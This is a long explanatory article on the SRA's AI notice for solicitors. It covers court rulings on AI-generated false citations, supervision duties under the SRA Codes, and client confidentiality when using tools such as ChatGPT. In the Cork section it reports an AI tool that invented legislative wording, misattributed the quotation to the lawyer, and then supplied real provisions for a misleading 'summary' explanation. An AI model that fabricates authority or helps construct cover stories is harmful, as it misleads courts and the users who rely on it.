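- Rasheed offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case. Munir's case was not on it. He eventually said that the firm had deleted the entry in March, three months before it started the proceedings.
- He said that his staff had no means of using AI, though they could all use Google.

Rasheed accepted that his brother had relied on AI-generated citations and could not say how many other cases Malik had worked on. The Upper Tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA and said its concerns about his evidence strengthened the case for doing so.

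The judges described the case as "principally about supervision". It made no difference to them whether a trainee or ChatGPT had put the errors in, because the qualified lawyer in charge should have found them. They thought a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own. Both let down the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help the junior improve. Supervisors must also make sure their staff know the dangers of using non-specialist AI for research and drafting, which Rasheed had not done.

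### An unregistered barrister in the Family Court

The SRA calls its next case *BCP v A Mother*, but the Family Court's judgment is headed *Re A, B, C, D* (2026). A local council had brought proceedings over the care of four children. Layla Parsons, a friend of their mother, had offered to look after them and represented herself in several applications to the court. She was also an unregistered barrister, meaning she had qualified but had no practising certificate, and she had done paid legal work for a company's customers.

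The judge, Recorder Howard, could not find some of the cases in Parsons's written argument, and asked the lawyers present to check it. They agreed that four citations or legal propositions were wrong. Parsons said that she had used a well-known public AI tool and had not realised that it could give incorrect information. She apologised immediately.

Howard did not object to Parsons using AI, provided that she protected the confidentiality of the proceedings, and he accepted that she had not meant to mislead him. He was more concerned by her later submissions, which focused on her right to use the tool and, in his view, played down the failure to check its output. He named her in the published judgment because she might offer legal services again, and future clients ought to know. Parsons reported herself to the Bar Standards Board after seeing a draft, but he thought he still needed to name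 her because the Board might take no action.

### Pinsent Masons and a rule that did not exist

In the most recent case, the false text was legislation. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and Pinsent Masons applied for an order transferring his cases to a replacement. Judges normally deal with these routine applications on paper. The draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability. Judge Mullen, a specialist insolvency judge, doubted that he could grant this release for company liquidations. On 20 March 2026 the court asked the firm what power he had to do so.

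The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) gives a rare view of what happened next, because the firm handed over 59 pages of conversation between a recently qualified solicitor, whom Mullen calls "Lawyer A", and an AI tool the firm was testing. The tool first suggested a rule that actually covers inspecting court files. When Lawyer A asked about rule 12.37 instead, the tool produced a paragraph (5) that expressly allowed the release. The wording read like real legislation but was invented. In the same answer, the tool advised checking it on the government's legislation website.

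Lawyer A passed the wording to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power herself and found none, so she assumed her colleague had found one she had missed. The partner, Steven Cottee, took the quotation at face value and said the draft letter looked "good to go". Poulton then gave the letter only a cursory review, because Cottee had already seen it.

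In the last half hour before sending the letter, Lawyer A again asked the tool for the exact wording of the rule. The tool could not retrieve it and wrongly identified Lawyer A as the source of the quotation. Lawyer A replied that the text was more of a paraphrase. The tool advised quoting the real rule or, failing that, rewording the passage so that it no longer looked like a quotation. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, kept the italics and the words "provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes later.

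Mullen looked up the rule. Paragraph (5) is about who may apply when one of the cases is an administration, a form of company rescue. The words in the letter appear nowhere in the insolvency rules, and on 14 April the court asked the firm where those words came from.

Lawyer A then pasted the genuine rule into the tool. This time it correctly answered that the wording did not exist and that the honest course was to admit this and withdraw the claim. Lawyer A did not want an apology and asked for a reason why the letter had mentioned paragraph (5). Lawyer A had told Poulton that the text was a summary, and she meanwhile wrote that they should explain it as "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A copied her message into the tool, which replaced X, Y and Z with real provisions. The firm then told the court that the wording was a summary and that nobody had intended it as a quotation.

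Mullen was "astonished". He ordered the letters' author and the responsible partner to explain in witness statements, which revealed that Lawyer A had used AI on the letters. Poulton and Cottee said they had not known this and accepted that they should have checked the text. Poulton added that she had not heard of hallucinations, although the firm's AI policy warned of them. The firm apologised, reported itself to the SRA and paid its former client's extra costs, including the cost of new solicitors, as the Law Society Gazette also reported.

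Mullen treated his published ruling as a public admonishment of the firm, Poulton and Cottee. He accepted that the two senior lawyers had not intended to mislead him, but found at least a prima facie case (enough evidence to call for an answer) that they had breached their duties not to mislead the court and not to waste its time. He called Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling", but thought it might show a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty, and left that question to the SRA. The firm's report had not named Lawyer A, who identified themself to the SRA after the hearing. Mullen therefore made no referral of his own, but gave the firm two working days to send the SRA his judgment.

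### Large and small firms, juniors and clients

Mason, in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI*, observed that most earlier cases involved individuals using AI with little oversight, and that *Cork* alarmed the leaders of law firms. Understandably so, since the firm involved, Pinsent Masons, has 490 partners in 29 offices and annual revenue of £680 million, according to Haynes Boone's *gradient descent into chaos*. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* argues that smaller firms face even greater risks because many use free online tools. That may be so, but the false rule got through at Pinsent Masons even though the firm had its own tool, a written policy and three solicitors on the matter.

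The firm's resources made more difference afterwards. The firm could produce its whole conversation with the AI tool and the internal messages, and Mullen relied on both when he accepted that the senior lawyers had been honest. Forey had deleted her list, and Rasheed's spreadsheet had no entry for the case. Neither could explain coherently where the false citations came from, and their judges drew unfavourable conclusions. Keeping a record of AI research is probably the cheapest lesson from these cases for a small practice to apply.

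*Cork* also shows that the danger extends beyond formal legal argument. The false rule appeared in a letter answering a judge's query about an uncontested application. Mullen considered the court particularly vulnerable there because no opponent would check what the firm wrote. Even when there are opponents, they do not reliably catch errors. Haringey's solicitor caught the invented cases, but the Home Office, which was looking for misleading statements in Rasheed's document, complained about other things.

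Parsons and Lawyer A used AI tools for their own work, and Mohammed probably did so by accident. Five other lawyers got the false material from somebody else: Amadigwe from a barrister, Hussain from his client, Rasheed from his brother, and Poulton and Cottee from a junior colleague. All five had to answer for the material, although none had asked AI for it. A firm that trains only the people who use AI would therefore miss much of the risk.

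The Upper Tribunal was hardest on the supervisor and Mullen on the junior, but they were considering different faults. The tribunal was comparing two failures to check. Mullen was worried that Lawyer A might have invented a cover story, which would be worse than carelessness at any level of seniority.

### Which points bind later courts

In English law, when a court has to decide a point of law, its ruling on that point binds lower courts. Later courts may find the judges' other remarks persuasive but need not follow them. Binding rulings and other remarks are often hard to tell apart, especially in Hamid hearings, where the court is mainly deciding what to do about particular lawyers.

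*Ayinde* has the most authority of the four. The High Court had to decide whether Hussain could excuse himself by pointing to his client's research, so its answer, that lawyers must check such material themselves, should bind lower courts. Other High Court judges will normally follow it. Paragraph 29 is less like a rule, because the word "likely" leaves each judge free to decide. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), a summary from the publisher of the official Law Reports, classes what the court said about its powers as "guidance". The judges also called for regulators to do more than publish guidance, and said the court will ask at future Hamid hearings whether managing partners and heads of chambers have done their part, but these are only remarks.

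Later judges have taken the guidance seriously but applied it somewhat differently. The High Court referred Forey and Hussain even though both had already reported themselves. The Upper Tribunal and Mullen each treated a self-report as removing the need for a court referral. A lawyer who self-reports promptly may therefore avoid a referral, but the regulator learns of the case either way.

The Upper Tribunal's online record lists *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026) as "Reported", which means lawyers can cite it freely in later immigration cases. The Upper Tribunal's ruling that a supervisor remains responsible for a junior's work should bind the First-tier Tribunal below it. The judges went further than they needed to in comparing supervisors with other lawyers, and in commenting on ChatGPT and confidentiality in paragraph 21, since they made no referral in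 that half of the case.

The other two decisions have little force as precedent. Recorder Howard is a part-time judge, and the Family Court ruling sets no precedent for other courts. Mullen ranks below a High Court judge. He said he was making no final findings of fact about the lawyers, and he left open whether a court can release a liquidator in this way.

The status of these decisions matters less to the SRA than to a party in a lawsuit, because a solicitor's duties not to mislead the court and to supervise properly come from the Code. But the High Court hears appeals from the SDT, so its view of those duties is likely to carry weight with the SDT.

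### How accurately the SRA describes them

The SRA quotes paragraph 29 correctly but is careless with the rest of *Ayinde*. It writes that the case involved false citations generated by AI. The client in *Al-Haroun* admitted this, but no judge found it proved against Forey. The SRA also writes that the solicitor and the barrister "faced a wasted costs application". The council made its successful application against Forey and the law centre, not against the solicitor, Amadigwe, personally.

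The SRA attributes both referrals to "improper" and "unreasonable" conduct. Those words come from Ritchie's earlier ruling on Forey and the law centre. The later court said its concerns about Amadigwe were how he had reacted to the council's letters and how he had chosen his barrister. *Al-Haroun* would have been a simpler example for solicitors, because the use of AI was admitted and the solicitor had checked nothing, but the SRA mentions it only as one of "two cases", without giving its name or facts.

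In the notice, the SRA uses the Upper Tribunal's decision almost entirely to support its points on confidentiality, and describes the case as mainly about inaccurate authorities generated by AI. The judges, however, said it was mainly about supervision. The SRA cites no case in the notice's several paragraphs on supervision, even though this one would have directly supported them.

The SRA correctly describes Parsons as an unregistered barrister who held herself out as a lawyer, but leaves out that she was representing herself. Howard said he was applying the standard for people without lawyers. The case therefore shows the minimum a court expects of anyone, and a solicitor should expect stricter treatment.

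Surprisingly, the notice omits *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, which the High Court summarised in an appendix to *Ayinde*. Bandla, a struck-off solicitor, cited 25 non-existent cases in his appeal. The SRA, the opposing party, pointed out the fakes well before the hearing, and the judge threw out the appeal as an abuse of process. The SRA may have left the case out because Bandla denied using AI, but Forey, the barrister in *Ayinde*, also denied using it.

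The SRA's notice has a single sentence on *Cork*, about errors resulting from "unchecked AI hallucinations". This fits the first letter, but the second was an explanation that the firm constructed after the event, and Mullen said it was not primarily the result of a hallucination. He also wrote that if the firm had given the true reason at that stage, with a proper apology, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure its clients did not pay for the mistake. The notice does not mention this, though a solicitor who has just received a judge's query would find it more useful than another reminder to check citations.

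## What must be checked, and who answers for the work?

Under the SRA's test, a case that a solicitor cites to a court should be genuine, relevant and verifiable, and should advance the argument, so a real case can still fail. In *Ayinde* the High Court listed suitable places to check: the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

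Grimshaw (2026), in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, referred two solicitors to the SRA over authorities that all seem to have existed. Their firm, AML Legal, was appealing on behalf of a client in a small claim about the return of goods. It cited *C v C* under another case's number for two legal points. The case supported neither point, and two more of the firm's authorities had nothing to do with the appeal, so the firm would have failed the SRA's test even if every reference had been correct.

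The test's wording has some minor flaws. It covers only "named case law authorities", although the false text in the Pinsent Masons case was legislation. Elsewhere in the notice, the SRA does say that lawyers must verify all the content of their submissions. "Advance the arguments" is also awkward, because paragraph 2.7 of the Code for Solicitors requires solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases that may affect the outcome, including unhelpful ones. The Upper Tribunal's judicial review claim form is better worded. The lawyer who signs it now confirms that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the proposition the lawyer cites it for.

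### The rules behind the test

Alongside the test, the SRA cites paragraph 2.4 of the Code, which allows solicitors to make only "properly arguable" submissions. A solicitor cannot properly argue that a court decided something it did not. Rasheed, the immigration solicitor whose brother drafted the false grounds, sent the tribunal a schedule of corrected authorities and argued that real cases supported his points. The tribunal was unimpressed because a wrong reference still sends the judge on a "fool's errand".

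The SRA also cites paragraph 2.2, which says that solicitors do not seek to influence the substance of evidence, for example by generating false evidence. This is odd because case law is not evidence. The paragraph would fit better if an AI tool added an invented fact to a witness statement, but even then the word "seek" suggests that the solicitor must have acted deliberately.

Paragraph 1.4 is much wider and forbids misleading clients, the court "or others", whether by an act, by an omission or by allowing someone else to do so. Reid and Talbot (2019), in *Bossing the Rules*, pointed out that earlier rules covered only solicitors who deceived the court or misled it knowingly or recklessly. The current rule, which took effect in November 2019, does not mention intention or care, so on its face a solicitor breaks it by misleading a court innocently. The SRA said it was unlikely to act over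 a simple error that the person corrected as soon as they noticed it. Reid and Talbot found this uncomfortable because solicitors must trust the regulator's discretion.

Paragraph 3.2 requires a competent service, which matters most when the work never reaches a court. For example, a client who abandons a good claim because a letter of advice cited an invented case has received an incompetent service.

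### Why "the AI did it" is no defence

The SRA writes that relying on AI output "would not be a suitable defence" for a lawyer who puts false citations before a court. One reason is that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights or duties. It therefore cannot owe a duty to the court, and the SRA cannot discipline it. The SRA was less definite in 2023, when its *Risk Outlook report* noted that the autonomy of some AI systems can make it harder to say who is responsible for their output.

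Legal personality can't be the whole explanation, though, because a trainee has it, and a solicitor who blames a trainee does no better than one who blames AI. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said that relying on AI research is "no different" from relying on a trainee's work. Either way, the solicitor chose to use the work and had the chance to check it.

A solicitor who honestly trusted a chatbot may still avoid the more serious findings of contempt or dishonesty, but only by admitting that they did not check. Contempt of court requires the lawyer to know that the material is false, or at least to have no honest belief that it is true. Negligence is not enough, which is partly why Grimshaw did not pursue contempt against AML Legal's solicitors.

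### From the drafter to the partners

The SRA makes every solicitor personally accountable for complying with the Code. Under paragraph 3.5, solicitors who supervise or manage others remain accountable for the work those people do and must supervise it effectively. Paragraph 3.6 requires them to ensure that the people they manage are competent and keep their knowledge up to date, which presumably now includes knowing that AI tools can produce citations to cases that don't exist.

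The firm has similar duties under the SRA's Code for Firms. It is accountable for work it carries out through others (paragraph 2.3). It must also have effective governance, systems and controls (2.1), competent managers and employees (4.3) and an effective system for supervising clients' matters (4.4). The COLP must take all reasonable steps to ensure that any serious breach is promptly reported to the SRA (9.1).

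Paragraph 8.1 makes the firm's managers, usually its partners or directors, responsible for the firm's compliance with its Code. If several people manage the firm, their responsibility is "joint and several", so the SRA can hold any one of them responsible for the whole of a breach.

These duties vary in strictness. The solicitor and the firm remain accountable for a junior's work, however carefully they supervised it. Whether supervision was "effective" depends on the arrangements, and one mistake does not prove them inadequate. The COLP has the most protection, because paragraph 9.1 requires only reasonable steps. Paragraph 8.1 has no such limit, so in theory a property partner could be held responsible for a breach that began in the litigation department.

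Under Rule 9.4 of the SRA's rules on authorising firms, at least one person who supervises a firm's regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years or more. That person can be a manager, an employee or someone from outside the firm. Other supervisors do not need three years' practice, although the SRA expects them to have appropriate experience.

Judges have placed the blame at different levels. In *Rodney*, a paralegal did the research, apparently with AI tools in the firm's case management software. Mahmood Hussain, a consultant solicitor (not the Hussain in *Al-Haroun*), reviewed the results without verifying the cases, and took full responsibility. Grimshaw still referred the firm's director, Kossar Qureshi, as well. She said she had not drafted or supervised the documents, and that software had put her name on one of them. Grimshaw struggled with this explanation because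 Qureshi's name was at the end of the written argument, where the author would normally sign. He found failures by both solicitors and by the firm's management.

Judge Charman took a different view of two fake citations by the firm Gordon & Thompson, calling them "in substance a failure of management". He did not refer the solicitor, Raphael Newton, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. Newton's name was on the statement of truth, the signed declaration that a document is accurate. He said a built-in research function had generated the cases, Solicitor News' *Judge blames firm management, not solicitor, for filing fake AI cases* reported. The judge had ordered the firm to pay wasted costs and understood that the SRA would therefore hear of the matter anyway, so his decision is weak support for a solicitor who hopes to blame the firm.

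### The June 2026 supervision guidance

The SRA added a passage on AI to its *Effective supervision* guidance on 12 June 2026, two months before the notice. The SRA (2026) presented the update as a response to *Mazur*, a Court of Appeal case about who may conduct litigation, and the news release announcing it does not mention AI.

The "conduct of litigation" means the formal steps in a court case, such as issuing a claim, which the Legal Services Act 2007 generally reserves for authorised lawyers. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the SRA had taken the position that unauthorised staff, such as paralegals, could only support an authorised lawyer in this work. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, interpreted the Act differently. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) mentions a report that criticised the failure to resolve this disagreement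 in 2022.

In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that unauthorised staff may perform these tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer, provided that the lawyer retains responsibility and properly directs, supervises and controls the work. The court left the practical details to the regulators, and the SRA's guidance grew from nine pages to 24.

The passage on AI is only two paragraphs long. The SRA tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work "looks like in practice", and to ensure that the output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual must retain ultimate responsibility for any legal service a firm delivers with AI's help. The passage is about how people should supervise work that AI has produced, although Legal Futures described it as dealing with AI tools that support supervision.

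The passage does not specify who should review AI output or how much of it they should read. The guidance on supervising people is more useful. A trainee needs more checking than someone with a long record of good work. Supervisors may check a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, but the sample should include work that the junior did not ask them to see. The SRA also cites one firm's rule that a partner or senior solicitor must approve every court document before it is filed.

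*Mazur* has some bearing on AI because it allows a solicitor to delegate a task but not the responsibility for it. The Law Society Gazette thought this principle was hard to reconcile with modern legal work, in which firms divide drafting and research among several people and partly automate it. As more people and tools handle a document, it becomes easier for each person to assume that someone else has checked it.

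### A trainee, an AI tool and twelve authorities

Suppose a trainee asks an AI tool to draft a skeleton argument, the written outline of a party's case that a judge reads before the hearing. The draft cites twelve authorities. This is plausible. Hogan Lovells' *AI in courts demands disciplined legal workflows* points out that trainees may be among the most frequent users of AI because they often do the first round of research and drafting.

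The trainee should look up all twelve authorities, read the relevant passages and note which paragraph supports each point. They should also tell the supervising solicitor which parts AI drafted. The SRA prescribes none of these steps, but without them the solicitor cannot tell what still needs checking.

The solicitor then has to decide how much to check personally, and sampling would be a poor choice. If one of the twelve authorities is false, checking three at random gives a 25% chance of finding it, and checking six gives only a 50% chance. A sample can show whether a trainee's work is generally good, because people tend to repeat their mistakes, but a false case may be the only error in an otherwise excellent document.

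No rule requires the solicitor to read all twelve cases personally. The Upper Tribunal expects the qualified lawyer in charge "to ensure that such documents are checked", and another competent person could do the checking. But the solicitor will answer for the result, and for a document of this size it is safer to open every case.

| Person | What they should do | What would prove it | If one authority is false |
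|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Look up and read all twelve authorities; disclose the use of AI | A list giving the source, paragraph and date of each check; the saved prompts and output | Possible breach of the Principles, especially if they claimed to have made checks that they had not |
| Supervising solicitor | Check the authorities against the judgments; approve the final version | A marked-up draft, a file note and an approval email | Probable breach of 1.4 and accountable under 3.5; also in breach of the duty to supervise if the check was poor |
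| Firm | Set rules for AI, train staff and require approval of court documents | The policy, training records and approval records | Accountable under 2.3; in breach of 2.1 or 4.4 if its systems were ineffective |
| COLP | Test whether staff follow the rules; see that serious breaches reach the SRA | File audits and a log of breaches | In breach of 9.1 only if they failed to take reasonable steps |
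| Partners | Give supervisors enough time; act on problems the COLP finds | Minutes and staffing decisions | Responsible under 8.1 if the firm has broken its Code |

The trainee's position is the least certain. The Code for Solicitors does not bind trainees, but the SRA's Principles extend to a firm's employees, and the SRA warns that it may act against employees for breaches they are responsible for. Russell-Cooke's *Codes of conduct clarity needed* says it is "not so clear" which rules apply to trainees individually. An honest trainee who missed one false case is probably in little danger, but the SRA could accuse a trainee of dishonesty for writing "checked" beside a case without opening it. The solicitor would still be accountable, though the trainee's lie would make the solicitor's failure look less serious.

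The records matter because paragraph 7.2 requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and paragraph 2.2 of the Code for Firms requires records that demonstrate compliance. They need not be elaborate, since the SRA accepts emails, file notes and time records as evidence of supervision and does not expect a note of every informal conversation. Records also help a firm find out how far an error has spread. Rasheed told the Upper Tribunal that he had found and deleted the old template he blamed for some of his false citations, but he could not say clearly what kind of document it was or how many other cases it had affected.

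If somebody discovers a false authority after filing, the firm should check everything it has sent to the court for others. AML Legal replaced its skeleton argument after the opposing barrister complained, and the new version acknowledged the earlier errors. Grimshaw counted this in the firm's favour, but the firm left two other documents with faulty authorities in the new bundle.

### Does human review catch the errors?

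Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had many of these safeguards when it filed an emergency motion (a request for urgent orders) in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. It was acting for the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026) that the motion contained inaccurate citations and other errors, including AI hallucinations.

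Lawyers at an opposing firm had found the errors, which took three pages to list, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reported that Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed everything it had filed in the case and found no other errors that it believed came from AI.

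The firm told the judge that it had comprehensive policies and training on AI but that its lawyers had not followed the policies. According to the letter, a second review also "did not identify the inaccurate citations" (Carrier Management, 2026). The failed review is more worrying than the ignored policies, because a firm can enforce its policies, but here a further check also missed the errors. A reviewer who reads a document for sense and style without opening the cases has almost no chance of catching a well-written fake. One incident cannot show how often review fails, though, because firms have no reason to announce the false citations their reviewers catch.

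Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily "automation bias". In its 2023 report on AI, the SRA warned that people often trust computers more than humans, according to New Law Journal's *Bias in AI* (2023). This general observation is a reason for caution, but it does not measure how many errors solicitors miss. Lawyers can also trust each other too much. Edward Levey KC, a barrister who specialises in professional negligence, told the Law Society Gazette that the Pinsent Masons case was a warning about both AI and junior colleagues. The senior lawyers in that case did not know AI was involved, so automation bias cannot explain why they failed to check.

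Lawyers disagree about whether checking AI text is like checking a junior's work. *Human in the loop*, an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, describes human review of AI as a "natural extension" of how senior lawyers already review juniors' work. Others are more dismissive of the idea that AI poses a special problem. Legal Business' *Bad lawyering or the tech's fault* quotes the law professor Michele DeStefano, who said that "a lot of this is just bad lawyering", and Maurice Allen, a recruiter and former City lawyer, who said that citations are "very easy to check".

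Patrick Herald, of the legal software supplier Access Legal, takes the opposite side in Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026). He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it suggests an occasional glitch in a system that is normally right. He argues that a model has no way to tell whether its output is right or wrong, and that lawyers won't know either unless they understand the technology. He also doubts that the profession's usual response to regulatory pressure changes much. Both AML Legal solicitors gave the court certificates from an online AI course, dated four days before the hearing. Qureshi's certificate came with a witness statement that used an out-of-date statement of truth.

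AI removes some of the usual signs that warn a reviewer of poor work. Poor legal work often contains clumsy drafting or obvious inconsistencies, whereas AI text is typically polished, as the Law Society Gazette noted. Supervisors may therefore need to ask juniors which sources they used and how they checked them. Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* gives the example of a junior who used repeated prompts to produce a clear, confident note on whether a commercial claim was out of time. The cases in the note were distinguishable, meaning that their facts differed enough for a court not to follow them. The junior would probably have noticed this by working through the cases.

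DeStefano and Allen are right about invented cases, which a search exposes in a minute or two. Their argument is weaker for the junior's note, where every case could pass that search, and it does not help with a case the tool left out. When the Upper Tribunal said it makes no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT inserts an error, it was talking about responsibility. That is compatible with Herald's view that AI work needs a different kind of review.

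Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate, gives checking a smaller role. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), she argues that output checking "is not a primary control". She expects the SRA to ask why a firm chose an AI system and what risks it identified beforehand. Firms would be wise to record both, but this is her prediction, not the SRA's stated policy. Her argument also fits the court cases badly. In *Ayinde*, *Rodney* and Rasheed's case, the solicitor could have prevented the trouble by looking up the authorities, and even a thorough record of the choice of software would not have replaced that check.

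### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Much of the checking is work a lawyer should do even without AI, such as reading cases before citing them. AI can save time on finding cases and writing the draft, but not on reading the cases. It also adds some work, because someone has to replace any false authorities and record the checks.

Whether AI saves the firm anything may depend on whose time it counts. Suppose, in an invented example, that the skeleton argument would take the trainee ten hours without AI, including three hours of reading. With AI, drafting takes one hour, reading still takes three, and replacing bad authorities and recording the checks takes another, so the trainee saves five hours. But the supervisor trusts the draft less and spends two extra hours on it. If an hour of the supervisor's time costs the firm three times as much as the trainee's, those two hours cost as much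 as six of the trainee's. The firm saves three hours of work overall but spends slightly more money. A tool that produced fewer bad citations, or a supervisor who needed only one extra hour, would lower the cost of using AI.

The International Bar Association's *AI, lawyers and law firms* recommends that firms consider both the time AI saves and the time review takes when they set fees. It also recommends that firms decide centrally how much time to spend on review, so that individuals don't do unnecessary work. Clients may resist paying for review. Olivier Roth, a policy manager at the SRA, reports one law firm's experience that some clients expect human-quality advice at the speed of AI. Roth writes in *Why AI governance matters* that "delivering fast cannot mean taking shortcuts."

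The burden on supervisors could grow. Beale & Co, a law firm, cites estimates that professional services firms will cut their headcount by 30–50% over ten years, mostly in junior roles. A smaller group of senior people would then have to review much more AI output without more time to do it. The SRA's supervision guidance already covers a similar problem in a fictional case study about a firm whose junior staff handle a large volume of high-risk work. The firm thinks it unrealistic for supervisors to see every file, so they check only a small sample. The SRA does not accept this as effective supervision and says such a firm "should resource its supervision accordingly".

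## When may client information be put into an AI tool?

A solicitor cannot take back a client's letter once an outside company has it. Paragraph 6.3 of both SRA Codes, which protects current and former clients, allows disclosure only if the law authorises it or the client consents. The legal exceptions cover matters such as reporting money laundering, and are unlikely to apply when a solicitor wants a document summarised. Whether client information may be put into an AI tool therefore depends mainly on what the client has agreed to and what the tool's provider does with the text.

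The SRA's guidance *Confidentiality of client information* cites *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), a House of Lords decision, for the point that the duty of confidentiality is "unqualified". A firm must keep the information confidential, not merely take reasonable steps to do so. Without the client's consent, it also must not use the information, or let others use it, except for the client's benefit. Training an AI provider's model on a client's letter does not benefit the client, so a firm that allowed this without consent would probably breach the duty even if no person read the letter.

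Consent must be specific enough for the client to know who will receive the information, when and why. The SRA asks whether the client would say they had agreed, or would be "surprised or concerned". A line about "using technology" in a firm's terms of business might well fail that test if the client did not know it covered a chatbot.

### Where a pasted letter goes

When a solicitor pastes a client's letter into a personal ChatGPT account, the text goes to computers run by OpenAI or its suppliers. Under its terms as of 2 December 2026, OpenAI stores content on these computers "in the US and around the world". A limited number of its staff and contractors may read it to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the model. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want it to review or use.

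OpenAI may also train its models on the letter. Users can opt out, but only for new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (13 March 2026). Training does not make the letter searchable by other users, and the model is unlikely to repeat a single letter word for word, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

Deleting a chat may not erase the client information in it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Files saved separately remain until the user deletes them too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025) reported that a US court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted,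 although some business customers were exempt. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. Until then, a solicitor who told a client that a deleted chat would be gone within a month could have been wrong through no fault of their own.

Other providers store data for different periods. The table below compares ChatGPT with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The Gemini information comes from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 13 October. The Claude information comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for personal accounts and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for business accounts.

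| Account | Training on chats | Normal storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Security or legal reasons |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training; up to two years if safety software flags the chat |
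| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Qualifying organisations can set the period | Legal requirements |
| Claude for business | Only with the customer's permission | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to two years if safety software flags the chat |

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. That protects the solicitor more than the client, whose name may still be in the text. Deleting the chat does not remove a copy that a reviewer has already seen.

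A solicitor who puts a client's letter into ChatGPT breaches confidentiality even if the letter is never published, because the company that receives it may read it and use it for its own purposes. The SRA quotes the Upper Tribunal's remark that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain. But ChatGPT is not open source, which would mean that anyone could inspect and reuse its code, and OpenAI does not publish its users' chats. It is harder to say whether putting a letter into ChatGPT also destroys legal professional privilege.

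### Why paying for a tool is not enough

The SRA's warning covers paid AI tools as well as free ones, and ChatGPT's plans show why. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the paid Plus and Pro plans share data for training by default, just as the free plan does. Business and Enterprise accounts do not share data for training by default.

The protection an AI tool gives client information can depend on the account used to sign in. When users sign in to Copilot Chat with a work or school account, Microsoft applies its "enterprise data protection" and does not train its foundation models on their prompts. The same terms may not apply when a solicitor uses Copilot through a personal account. A firm's policy that permits "Copilot" or "ChatGPT" without specifying the type of account is therefore too vague.

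### The safeguards the SRA expects

The contractual safeguards that the SRA wants for client data are promises that the firm can enforce against the provider. Technical safeguards include encryption and limits on who can open a file, while organisational ones are the firm's own arrangements, such as training staff and deciding which matters they may use the tool for. Firms should also satisfy themselves that:

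- client data stays in a secure environment;
- no unauthorised third party can access it;
- nobody uses it to train AI models unless this is explicitly authorised and appropriate;
- nobody keeps it longer than necessary.

Business accounts come much closer to this than personal ones. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI handles customers' personal data only on their instructions, binds its staff to confidentiality and reports security breaches without undue delay. When the contract ends, it returns or deletes the data if the customer tells it to. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* adds that OpenAI encrypts the data in storage and in transit.

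Keeping out unauthorised third parties is harder, because a provider usually relies on other companies. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), dated 9 July, names 19 outside companies that may handle business customers' data, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon for computing power, though not all of them handle every customer's data. If OpenAI's software flags content as breaking its policies, OpenAI may send samples to outside reviewers. For ChatGPT Business, these include staff of TaskUs in the Philippines. For the more expensive Enterprise version, the same companies review only GPTs (customised chatbots).

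A firm that does criminal or family work should look closely at that term. Its documents routinely describe violence and abuse, so they may be more likely than a lease to be flagged. The firm has authorised the reviewers by signing the contract, but its client may never have heard of them. The SRA does not say in the notice whose authorisation counts, or who must authorise training. Since paragraph 6.3 depends on the client's consent, the safer reading is that the client must agree to training.

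The list of companies can also change after a firm has signed up. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subcontractor for some Microsoft 365 Copilot services in June 2026, so OpenAI's computers may now handle requests that previously stayed on Microsoft's. OpenAI's own contract gives customers 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the two sides cannot agree, either may end the contract or the affected service. Specialist legal products can involve a further company. The Law Society's *Generative AI* guide warns that a tool built on another company's model may pass details such as file names and document authors to that company.

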